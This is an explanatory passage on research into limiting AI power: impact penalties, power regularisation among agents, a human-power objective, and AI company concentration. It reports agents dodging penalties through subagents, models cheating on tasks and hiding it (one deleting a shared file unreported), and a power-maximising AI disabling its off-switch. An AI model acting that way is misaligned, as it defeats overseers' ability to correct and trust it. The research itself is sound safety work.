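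This works only if useful actions earn more reward per unit of penalty than dangerous ones. The ratio of reward to penalty is 0.8/0.1, or 8, for using the cart and 1/0.5, or 2, for taking over. If the penalty for using the cart were 0.45 instead, its ratio would be about 1.8. As the designer lowered λ, the robot would then go straight from doing nothing to taking over.

AUP is also an odd penalty for limiting accumulation. Suppose the robot has already raised both abilities to 100. It would still have them if it did nothing, so AUP doesn't penalise it for keeping them. The scale is now 200, so the penalty for another gain of 6 and 4 is 0.05 instead of 0.5. The penalty on each further unit of power therefore falls as power grows, whereas in the models discussed earlier it has to rise.

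### Five small grids

The first experiments used small grids in which a simulated agent could move in four directions or do nothing for up to 20 steps. Each grid tested for one mistake that the task reward did not mention:

- pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could get it out;
- bumping into a person;
- disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the run after two steps;
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back;
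- stopping a pallet that was on its way to someone.

The agent had 30 random auxiliary rewards and a penalty weight of 0.67. It learned the action values over 6,000 practice runs. Turner compared the full method, which could look nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid, with several variations:

| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
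| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Looks one step ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Compares with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Compares with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Penalises only lost ability | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The failures depend heavily on the baseline, the situation with which the penalty compares the agent's actions. If the baseline is the starting state, the feedback penalises the agent even for changes it did not cause, so it has a reason to stop the pallet from moving. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks in that world, so saving it counts as a lasting change. The agent then collects its reward for the rescue and puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

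At every step, full AUP compares the agent's action with doing nothing from then on. That avoids both problems, but the comparison has to cover enough future steps. In the off-switch grid, an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent remains on, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.996. The ability to collect this reward is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits a step. A one-step comparison therefore gives a difference of only 1, even though the agent's real choice is between staying on and being shut down.

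The experiments also showed that the penalty can stop the agent from completing its task. Reaching the goal ended the run, and with it the agent's ability to do anything else, so the scaled penalty for finishing was always λ. The task reward was 1, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1. However, the designers did not need a good guess at the right goal, since five random auxiliary rewards were enough.

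### A larger test in SafeLife

These grids had only dozens of states. SafeLife, a test environment based on John Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, has billions. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) said that AUP needed more research before anyone could use it in such large environments.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested such a penalty. The agent earned reward for making grey cells or removing red ones, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells, which the reward ignored. The penalty used a single auxiliary reward, the output of a small neural network trained to compress each view of the grid into one number. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps to train this network, spent a million steps learning the action values for the auxiliary reward, and then trained on its task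 for 3.9 million steps while the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Some tasks needed a longer schedule.

| Task | Disturbance, compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells (easy) | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Make grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Make grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

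The higher rewards are surprising because a penalty usually lowers an agent's reward. Turner and colleagues suggest the penalty may have helped the agent learn faster. A simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value protected green cells better in two of the tasks where little changed on its own. But when new cells appeared at random, an agent with this simpler penalty usually earned no reward.

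At a final penalty weight of 0.5, the AUP agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. The researchers tested each agent on the grids it had trained on, but AUP still reduced disturbance in a separate experiment that used a new grid for every run.

These are good results for avoiding side effects, but disturbing a green cell does not count as gaining power. Only the off-switch grid experiment tested whether an agent would give up power when its designers wanted it to.

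### Power held by something the agent has built

The penalty depends on Qᵢ(s, a), which is what the agent itself could achieve. If the agent builds a second machine, or subagent, that it doesn't control, that machine's abilities may not affect the penalty.

Suppose the warehouse robot builds a helper that takes over the other robots and delivers all the parcels. If the first robot ever tries to clear the aisles or charge the batteries, the helper is programmed to adjust its behaviour so that the first robot does exactly as well as before. The first robot's two abilities remain at 10, so its penalty is zero. From then on it does nothing, which also incurs no penalty because the formula compares doing nothing with itself. The task reward is 1 whatever the penalty weight λ, so no value of λ can make the cart the better choice.

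*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, an essay by Stuart Armstrong, illustrates this objection on a grid. The agent assembles a subagent from three nearby parts and programs it to do nothing for its first two turns. The agent could still walk to the button that defines the auxiliary reward as quickly as before, so switching on the subagent incurs no penalty. After two turns, the subagent is free to do anything.

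The trick resembles splitting holdings among nominal identities, except that the agent must give up control. If the agent could order the subagent to press the button, the subagent's speed would count as the agent's own, and the penalty would rise.

Adding the subagent's abilities to the penalty is hard because it requires first deciding what counts as a subagent. Armstrong points out that a boulder the agent has set rolling could serve the same purpose, and it makes no sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it tried. One reader of the essay noted that the formula also doesn't distinguish subagents from people. If the designer drops the comparison with doing nothing, the agent has a reason to stop any nearby human from getting too good at the auxiliary goals.

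The same problem can arise without a subagent. The penalty measures what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can lower it by limiting its own future options. For example, an agent that makes itself unable to turn can walk past the button without becoming able to press it.

### Turner's reply

Turner responded by dropping the auxiliary rewards and penalising the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. An agent usually gains power because power helps with that goal. It may be able to gain power without changing its ability to pursue random goals, but power that helps with its own goal increases the ability being penalised. Building a subagent that kept this ability low to avoid the penalty would be pointless, because the subagent would not help the agent achieve its goal.

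In the revised version, the penalty is

λ × (gain in ability to pursue the task) / (loss from doing nothing)

The gain is how much more task reward the agent could collect after the action than after doing nothing, excluding immediate reward. Losses of ability do not count. The penalty divides this gain by how much worse it would be to do nothing for one step than to take the best action, which keeps the penalty from fading as the agent grows more powerful. In the off-switch grid, an agent with this penalty disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, while the simple one-step version of AUP did so at every λ up to 1.

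The reply works only if doing nothing for one step is a fair comparison, and a careful agent can make it unfair. Suppose the agent needs ten turns to build a powerful subagent. If it finishes on time, the subagent spends turn 11 holding the agent back and starts work on turn 12. If the agent pauses for a turn and finishes on turn 11, the subagent skips the delay and also starts on turn 12. Pausing and building therefore lead to the same total reward, so building never looks like a gain. Once the subagent exists, the agent does nothing and incurs no penalty.

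Turner accepted that this problem remained but did not think it was fatal, because researchers had fixed many earlier flaws in the method. The reply also assumes that the designer knows what the agent is pursuing and that collecting immediate reward, which the formula no longer penalises, is harmless. Turner has since said that treating a reward function as the agent's goal is a misconception. Rewards change an agent during training, but the agent may end up pursuing something other than reward.

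### Lost ability is easier to protect than gained ability is to limit

Subagents are much less useful for avoiding a penalty on *lost* ability. In another of Armstrong's examples, there is only one set of legs, and the agent is penalised whenever it becomes less able to reach the button than if it had never acted. If it gives its legs to an independent subagent, it can no longer reach the button and is penalised. It can avoid the penalty only by keeping the subagent obedient, so that it can still order the subagent to press the button.

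Armstrong concludes that subagents let an agent become stronger than the penalty is supposed to allow, but not weaker. This is a problem for limiting power, because a penalty on lost ability can stop an agent from breaking equipment or closing off options but doesn't limit how much power it gains. In the grid experiments, the version that penalised only losses failed the off-switch test, because an agent loses nothing by avoiding shutdown.

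Penalising both increases and decreases in an agent's abilities makes the penalty harder to evade but doesn't rule evasion out. Armstrong compares evading it to keeping little cash in your pocket while carrying a bank card, so that you can always get more. An agent could similarly keep a subagent that obeys it just enough to leave its abilities unchanged. With many auxiliary rewards, the agent would have to do this for all of them at once, which a highly capable agent might manage.

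### Today's language-model agents

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) requires calculating how well an agent could pursue other goals from any state. That was feasible in a grid world, but an agent that writes software, sends emails and searches the web has no manageable list of states. AUP also compares each action with doing nothing, which may not be neutral if people are waiting for the agent's work.

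Some researchers instead measure empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates it from records of what agents did, without a list of goals. The paper warns that optimising for empowerment can encourage agents to game the measure, in line with Goodhart's law. Turner notes that empowerment can change abruptly depending on how far ahead one looks.

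*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's formula but replaces the action values with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be any program that scores actions, such as a smaller AI model. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The penalty weight adapts to the harm observed, like the learned weights described earlier.

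In Overman and Bayati's tests, weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent as it repaired software. In a set of text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations without giving up much reward. They also prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed a target the user chooses, provided that enough caution always makes the agent safe.

This is the most practical descendant of AUP so far, but it limits power only if the overseers' scores reflect power. The guarantee also covers only an average, so a target of 1% allows one harmful outcome in a hundred. An agent might need only one to gain power that nobody could take back, and the controller would then raise the penalty weight too late to prevent it.

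Other experiments show that language models can overreact to a penalty. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents could do each other favours, some of which harmed an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall, down from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of errors they had caused seemed to help the agents choose safer ways to grant favours instead of refusing.

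*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) reports a stronger reaction. The researchers wanted a model to look up safety rules only when it needed them, so they tried giving it a small penalty for each lookup. Even a penalty of 0.1 led the model to stop looking up the rules altogether, and it reasoned less well than a model trained with their preferred method. If a developer penalised an agent for acquiring computing power or access to accounts, the agent might similarly stop acquiring them even when the job required it.

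The opposite danger is that an agent learns to avoid the penalty without changing what it does. There are no good figures for how often this happens with penalties on power, but the security company Gray Swan began publishing figures in December 2026 for how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

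Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the rate for Gemini 4 Neon, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the others:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, warns that a model rewarded in training for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the actual work. Similarly, a model trained with a penalty on measured power could learn to lower the measurement without reducing its power. Cheating is different from gaining power, though, and a model that cheats on a storage task may have no tendency to resist shutdown.

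The wide range is also relevant to Thorstad's complaint that the theorems ignore designers. Two models from Google differ by more than 50 percentage points, so what developers do evidently matters a great deal, although no developer in the table has eliminated cheating.

Britain's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the scope of the task. None of its tests told a model to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the Institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and when asked afterwards, they described this as wrong less than half the time. The Institute treats its figures as minimums because the AI model it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

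Even a low rate of cheating adds up, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. At 0.8%, they would cheat about eight times in every thousand opportunities.

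## AI objectives that keep power spread among many

Attainable utility preservation and the methods derived from it limit what one agent can do. They don't account for how much power anyone else has, so an agent that stays weak itself could still help one person dominate everyone else. Two other designs address how power is distributed. Power regularisation trains each agent in a team to avoid depending too heavily on its partners. The human-power objective gives an AI system the goal of increasing people's power, with the most weight on those who have least.

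### How much damage one partner could do

A team of AI agents that learns only to maximise its reward may make every member indispensable. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) give the example of an assembly line, which produces more than separate workers would but stops if one agent fails. They propose penalising this kind of dependence, and they define power as influence over others' rewards.

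Suppose agents i and j work together, each following its usual policy, or rule for choosing actions. Agent j's one-step adversarial power over i is the difference between two amounts:

- the total reward i can expect if j behaves as usual;
- the total reward i can expect if j takes the worst possible action for i, once, and then returns to its usual policy.

If i expects 10 and j's worst move would leave it with 4, j has a power of 6 over i. If all of j's actions would harm i equally, j has no power over i, because the harm doesn't depend on what j chooses. A partner that already does its worst at every step also has no power by this measure. The measure therefore identifies partners who behave well now but might stop.

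Each agent then maximises

task reward − λ × (power that others have over it, added up over every step)

With more than two agents, the penalty uses the average power of the other agents.

This penalty falls on the agent that is exposed to power, whereas baseball's luxury tax falls on the one that holds it. The exposed agent can lower the penalty only by arranging its work so that it needs its partner less. A manufacturer does much the same when it pays extra to keep a second supplier.

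### The price of playing safe

Li and Dennis illustrate the trade-off with a one-move game for two players. Each can play X, which is productive but vulnerable, Y, which is safe, or Z, which earns nothing and ruins a partner who played X. A player's reward depends on both moves:

| Player's move | Partner plays X or Y | Partner plays Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, both players choose X and get 3 each. But a partner who switched to Z would cut the other player's payoff to 0, so playing X gives the partner a power of 3, while playing Y gives the partner none. With the penalty, X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is still worth 2, so Y, the safe move, is better once λ exceeds 1/3.

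A larger version of the game has a range of compromises. The last column follows from the same calculation:

| Move | Usual reward | Reward if attacked | Partner's power | Best if λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 5 | below 0.2 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.4 to 0.67 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 to 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | above 1 |

Each step down lowers reward by half a point but removes less power than the step before, so the last steps to complete safety lose the most reward per unit of power removed.

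In games with many moves, the penalty has to apply in every state, including states that the agents reach only after something has gone wrong. If it applied only at the start, the agents could shrink it by earning as much as possible after a bad move, since the calculation allows for only one bad move. Agents that had worked separately would then form an assembly line as soon as one of them misbehaved, relying more on that partner because it had failed.

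Li and Dennis also prove that the penalised game always has an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Nash's theorem guarantees this for ordinary finite games, but it doesn't directly cover a penalty that depends on the players' policies as well as their actions. Li and Dennis therefore construct a second game with no penalty, in which an adversary takes control of a partner for one step with probability p. Nash's theorem applies to this game, and if p equals λ, each policy is worth the same in both games. In the one-move game, for example, a player who chooses X gets 3 with probability 1 − λ and 0 with probability λ, an average of 3 − 3λ.

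The proof gives λ a practical meaning, which few penalty weights have. λ is roughly the chance that a partner will break down or turn hostile, so a designer could estimate it from records of past failures. However, an equilibrium can still be unsafe. For example, both players in the small game still choose X when λ is 0.2.

### Two cooks and a shared pot

Two training methods are based on these two games. Sample-based power regularisation (SBPR) trains the agent in the game with the adversary. At each step, with probability λ, it replaces the partner's action with a harmful one, and the agent learns to cope. Power regularisation via intrinsic motivation (PRIM) calculates the partner's power at every step and subtracts λ times that amount from the agent's reward.

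Li and Dennis tested both in a version of Overcooked, a cooking game on a small grid. One agent could reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needed three of the same ingredient. The agents shared a pot in the middle, and each also had a private pot further away. In the time available, they could make nine soups if one of them used the shared pot, or eight if both used their private pots. The shared pot was risky because the other agent could add the wrong ingredient, and neither agent could remove it.

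With λ at 0.25, the results over five training runs were:

| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |

The power figures can exceed the reward because they add up the possible loss at every step. PRIM earned 10% less reward and reduced each agent's exposure by about 60%. At those figures, the trade is worthwhile for any λ above roughly 0.08.

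In a second version, the ingredients were chemicals, and mixing the wrong ones caused an explosion that subtracted 100,000 points. Li and Dennis set λ at 0.0001. Without a penalty, the agents' average exposures were about 140,000 and 242,000. PRIM lowered them to 138 and 132, again reducing the reward by about 10%. SBPR left them at about 297,000 and 78,000, because an attack that happens once in 10,000 steps provides very few examples to learn from. This is a serious weakness because a penalty on exposure would be most useful against rare disasters.

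PRIM is limited instead by needing a simulator that can go back a step, because it calculates power by trying the partner's harmful action and usual action from exactly the same state. This is possible in a simulated kitchen but not in a hospital or a power grid. Li and Dennis suggest that agents could learn a simulator instead, but the power calculations would then be only as accurate as that simulator.

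The measure also covers only one bad action at a time, so a partner who could do serious harm only through several moves in a row may seem harmless at each of them. And because it is applied to partners one by one, it can miss the power of groups. Two agents might back each other up, so that a third loses nothing if either fails but everything if both do. The measure would assign each of them zero power over the third, although together they control what happens to it.

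Averaging also means that the penalty would discourage dependence without favouring spreading it among partners. If an agent has three partners whose powers over it are 9, 0 and 0, the average is 3, the same as if each partner had a power of 3. Penalising the largest of the three powers, or their squares, would favour spreading them out. Li and Dennis leave the choice of formula to future work, and both kitchen experiments had only two agents. They also tested a four-agent game about dividing coins, where both methods found the best moves for the values of λ they tried.

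### Trusting what a partner says

Agents can also have power over each other through what they communicate. *The Power in Communication* (Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi, 2024) extends the penalty to messages by measuring how much an agent would lose if it received the most harmful message its partner could send.

In one test, three predators had to find a prey on a five-by-five grid. Each could see only the squares next to it, so sharing information helped. Predators trained without the penalty always succeeded when they could communicate and cooperate. Their success rate fell to 84% when the researchers switched communication off, and to zero when they could communicate but had competing interests. Predators trained with the penalty succeeded every time in all three conditions, including those they had not trained in.

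Another test shows that distrust can lower rewards. A blue agent and a red agent each had a door to open, and they earned more the sooner both doors were open. With the usual training, the blue agent trusted its partner's message, and the pair finished in two steps for a reward of 1. With the penalty, the blue agent took three steps and earned 0.46 in training. When the messages were hostile, however, it earned 0.50, compared with 0.37 for an agent trained without the penalty. Whether the penalty is worthwhile depends on how often messages are hostile. Piazza and colleagues note that designers have to tune it for each environment, and that looking at partners individually may miss the power of a coalition.

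### Counting what a person can achieve

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025; revised August 2026) proposes the human-power objective for AI systems that deal with people. Here, power means people's ability to reach many goals. The AI considers a long list of goals that a person might have and estimates how well they could achieve each one, without trying to work out what anyone actually wants.

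For each goal, the AI calculates the person's attainment, C. This is the probability that they would reach the goal if they pursued it, multiplied by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. Someone with a 90% chance of reaching a goal in two steps has an attainment of about 0.88 if the factor is 0.99. The calculation uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, habits and expectations of each other.

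The person's power is then

I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all goals)

and the unit is the bit. A person who can reach any one of two goals for certain has 1 bit, and someone who can choose freely among eight has 3. The exponent ζ (zeta) has to be above 1, which rewards reliability, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Compare a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own. The coin tosses make four outcomes possible, but the person can reach each of them only half the time. The sum is 4 × 0.5², or 1, and the power is 0 bits.

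This measure depends on goals, unlike empowerment, the measure of influence mentioned earlier. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an assistant that maximises empowerment may prefer a control panel with hundreds of useless settings to a simple one that gets people everything they might want. In simulations of random environments, the two kinds of measure were correlated but often gave different situations the highest score.

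### From one person to many

An AI that empowers only its own user can weaken everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on small grids with movable boxes. The assistants were trained either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, they reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on their abilities and training objective. Neither objective rewarded harming the bystander. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, ended up staying on the square that the bystander was trying to reach.

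Heitzig and Potham therefore combine everyone's power into a single number:

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

where ξ (xi) sets the strength of the aversion to inequality. Take two people who have 6 bits between them, and set ξ at 1:

| Individual power | Sum of 2^(−I) | Aggregate P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 bits | 1/2 + 1/32 = 0.531 | 0.91 |
| 2 and 4 bits | 1/4 + 1/16 = 0.313 | 1.68 |
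| 3 and 3 bits | 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25 | 2 |

The even split scores highest, although it gives the two people only 16 options in total (8 each), while the most unequal split gives them 34 (2 and 32). If one person stays at 1 bit, the aggregate can never exceed 1, however powerful the other becomes, so an AI with this objective gains almost nothing by giving the more powerful person even more power.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the formula from a list of axioms. Some are hard to dispute, such as that names don't matter and that more power for one person, with no change for the others, raises the total. The rest determine its shape:

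- People whom a choice doesn't affect should have no influence on it. This makes P depend on a sum with one term for each person.
- Adding an all-powerful person should change nothing, so that person's term must be zero.
- If a delay lowers everyone's chances by the same factor, the ranking of situations should stay the same. Such a delay takes the same number of bits from everyone, and only exponential curves and straight lines keep the ranking unchanged.
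- Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their order, should raise the total. Of the remaining curves, only −2^(−ξI) does this.

The logarithm comes from a final axiom about independent choices. Anyone who accepts all the axioms can choose little besides the value of ξ. Concern for inequality is itself one of the axioms, so the mathematics doesn't prove that an AI ought to have it.

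The AI also looks ahead, giving extra weight to periods when P would be low and to the risk of bad outcomes. It then maximises softly, so it usually, but not always, picks the best action. Each action's probability is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-term score in bits. If β is 5, an action that scores one bit more is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to strict maximisation because their measure surely misses some aspects of power, and an AI that maximised that measure strictly might sacrifice those aspects.

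### What such an AI would do

Most of the evidence about this objective comes from calculations in very simple situations, such as deciding how many options to offer a person. Suppose the person is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. With ζ at 2, Heitzig and Potham's formulas give this person about 0.6 bits of power for a menu of two and 1.1 for a menu of six. For a menu of twenty, the figure falls back to about 0.6 because the person so often chooses wrongly. The AI would therefore offer about six options.

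Similar reasoning leads the AI to ask for confirmation. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the person's attainment by 1%, the AI does best to ask once before acting. Asking once raises attainment from about 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time would lower it slightly. The AI also has a reason to make binding promises, since people can plan better when they know how it will respond. If money buys power in proportion to the amount spent, the AI's objective favors dividing money equally.

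Some of the predicted behaviour is less desirable. The AI might mislead people about what others will do if that would help them coordinate. It might also gain more power from its own research than people do, because only the AI could understand some of the findings.

An AI designed to increase human power would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because permanently losing its help would reduce people's power. It would leave a pause button working only if people were unlikely to use it often. In one example, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it, and the AI allows pausing only if the chance that the person will pause it is below about 1 in 11 at each step. In the grid experiments on attainable utility preservation, disabling an off-switch counted as a failure. Heitzig and Potham reply that this behaviour isn't clearly bad, because the AI would resist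 only when doing so increased human power. But the AI relies on its own estimate of how useful it is, so it would be more likely to disable the button if it overestimated its usefulness.

In the 2025 paper's only experiment, a locked door on a small grid separated a person from a goal that the AI knew nothing about. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then step out of the way. This is encouraging evidence that an AI can be helpful without knowing what someone wants. But the experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test whether the objective spreads power among several people.

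In the closest test with more than one person, Yang and colleagues trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, this joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. A plain sum does not penalise inequality, so Heitzig and Potham's formula, which does, might protect the bystander better, though it could reduce the user's reward further.

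### Exposure and evenness

The two designs can evaluate the same situation differently. Suppose one AI system runs everything and uses its position to give each of two people 3 bits of power. The human-power objective gives this a score of 2. If the same two people lived without the AI and had 2.9 bits each, the score would be 1.9. The AI-run world scores higher because each person has slightly more power and the formula doesn't count the AI's own power.

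Power regularisation would give the opposite result for almost any substantial λ, because the AI could take everything from both people with one hostile action. But it would not penalise a world where one person had 5 bits and another had 1, provided that neither could hurt the other, because it limits how much people depend on each other rather than how unequal they are. A designer who wanted to limit both dependence and inequality would need both terms, and nobody has yet tested them together.

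### Dependence on the model of people

Both measures depend on what would happen if someone acted differently. For the human-power objective, the AI predicts this using its own model of how people pursue their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their results hold for real people only as far as such a model is accurate.

Yang and colleagues' experiments show how much an assumption about a bystander's behaviour can change the outcome. Some of their assistants could freeze the bystander for three steps. When these assistants were trained to infer the user's goal, the bystander ended up disempowered in 96% of the layouts, compared with 27% when they were trained to increase the user's empowerment. The researchers explain the difference by pointing out that the empowerment calculation assumed the bystander moved at random. The assistant had already allowed for the bystander's movements,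 so by its own calculation it had little to gain by stopping them. The gentler behaviour therefore seems to have come partly from an inaccurate model of the bystander, and a more realistic model might have removed it.

The measure also depends on how the list of possible goals is written. Suppose the list has 60 goals about what to eat and 4 about where to live, and a person can reach all of them, which gives them log₂ 64, or 6 bits, of power. If the AI confined them to one town, they could still reach 61 goals and would have 5.93 bits. The loss looks trivial only because whoever wrote the list described meals in more detail than homes. Heitzig and Potham recognise that such lists are open to distortion and manipulation, and they suggest making every possible state of the world a goal instead. Someone would still have to decide how finely to divide the world into states.

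A biased model is particularly dangerous when the AI benefits from the bias. If the AI helps to build the model, it can raise its score by overestimating how capable people are, much as a bank can lower its score by shrinking in December. Heitzig and Potham call this risk wishful thinking and ask independent researchers to try to break the whole approach.

### An AI that manages everyone's power

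Even a perfect model would leave the AI in charge of how much power each person has. The objective counts what people can achieve given what the AI plans to do. If someone can reach eight goals only because the AI chooses to help, the objective still credits them with 3 bits of power, even though the AI could withdraw its help whenever its calculation changed.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) instead measures a person's power by what they can guarantee whatever the AI does. The idea comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as not being subject to someone else's arbitrary will. By that standard, a kind master takes away a servant's freedom even if he never gives an unwelcome order. Under Oberman's measure, the person with eight goals would have much less than 3 bits of power if the AI could block most of them.

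Oberman's paper concerns an AI that can only give advice. It tracks the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and each round can raise this fraction:

new reliance = (1 − decay) × old reliance + cultivation × (1 − old reliance)

If the AI's messages turn a tenth of a person's remaining independence into reliance in each round, and none of that reliance decays, reliance reaches 65% after ten rounds. Oberman proves that the more a person relies on the AI, the less they can guarantee for themselves, assuming the AI can recommend anything the person might have done anyway.

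An AI rewarded for approval may benefit from building up this reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the best strategy builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15, so a safety test with short sessions would miss the problem. Heitzig and Potham's AI aims to increase human power rather than win approval, so it wouldn't have the same incentive. It could still create dependence as a side effect, because help that people rely on counts as power.

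The proposal itself includes a partial remedy. The designer can make the AI assume that at every step it has a small chance of breaking down, or of turning into a system that tries to minimise human power. The AI would then have a reason to teach people skills and leave them with alternatives. This brings the human-power objective closer to power regularisation, where λ plays a similar role to this assumed probability. The result then also depends on what probability someone chooses.

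### Who sets the numbers

Changing ξ can reverse the AI's decisions. Suppose the AI can give two people either 1 and 5 bits or 1.5 bits each. If ξ is 1, the unequal division scores 0.91 and the equal one 0.5, so the AI chooses the unequal one. If ξ is 3, the unequal division scores 3.0 and the equal one 3.5, so it chooses the equal one.

Heitzig and Potham originally chose 1 because it protects a person's last choice between two options. If two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can justify reducing the other to zero. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because it covers a trade with only one other person. If three people have 1 bit each, the AI would take away one person's last choice in order to raise the other two above 2 bits. In general, the last choice is safe against gains by k other people, each starting with 1 bit, only if

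k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

Protecting it against a million people would therefore require a ξ of about 20, and against eight billion, about 33. At these values, the aggregate depends almost entirely on the person with the least power, so the AI would give up enormous benefits for everyone else to help that person slightly.

The aggregate also depends on the number of people. If two people have 3 bits each, adding a third with 3 bits lowers the aggregate from 2 to about 1.4. An AI that could influence how many children people had might therefore steer them toward fewer. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind, along with disputes over who counts as human.

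Data on past failures can help a designer choose λ, but no measurement can determine the right ξ. Yang and colleagues, whose joint objective gave the user and the bystander equal weight, likewise write that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. The company that trains the AI would probably choose ξ, and if it sells the AI to the user, it has a commercial reason to give the bystander less weight.

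## Fines and levies on AI companies, set against their growth

The company that trains an AI system usually chooses the numbers in the system's objective, so limits on concentration have to apply to the company as well as the software. Governments can already fine AI companies for some kinds of misconduct, and campaigners want to tax the companies or their owners. Here, power means control of resources. We measure it mostly by revenue, which is also the basis for several of the fines.

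### How likely is extreme concentration?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both happen would therefore count about 11.5% towards their overall estimate.

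A head of government plays a part in most of that 23%. In one of the two likeliest routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, a democracy's elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%. This figure is lower mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the growing threat and could step in.

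That 8% is already based on the assumption that a government is willing and able to act. The figure would presumably be higher if governments lost the ability to penalize companies, so it is a poor argument for doing without those penalties.

The numbers are very uncertain. nonplus gives wide ranges and describes them as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model, which is itself based on more detailed gut estimates. Small changes in the inputs to such a model can greatly change its result. If a takeover needed five steps, each with a 75% chance of succeeding, the overall chance would be 24%. It would be 12% at 65% per step and 44% at 85%. Few people can tell a 75% chance from a 65% one in a situation that has never occurred.

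Other writers rank the company routes higher but don't give them a number. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI, and warns that it could happen even in an established democracy. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) thinks the leading company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI systems begin to improve AI very quickly. But she notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other in capability, so no company yet has the lead these scenarios require.

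### What the law can charge

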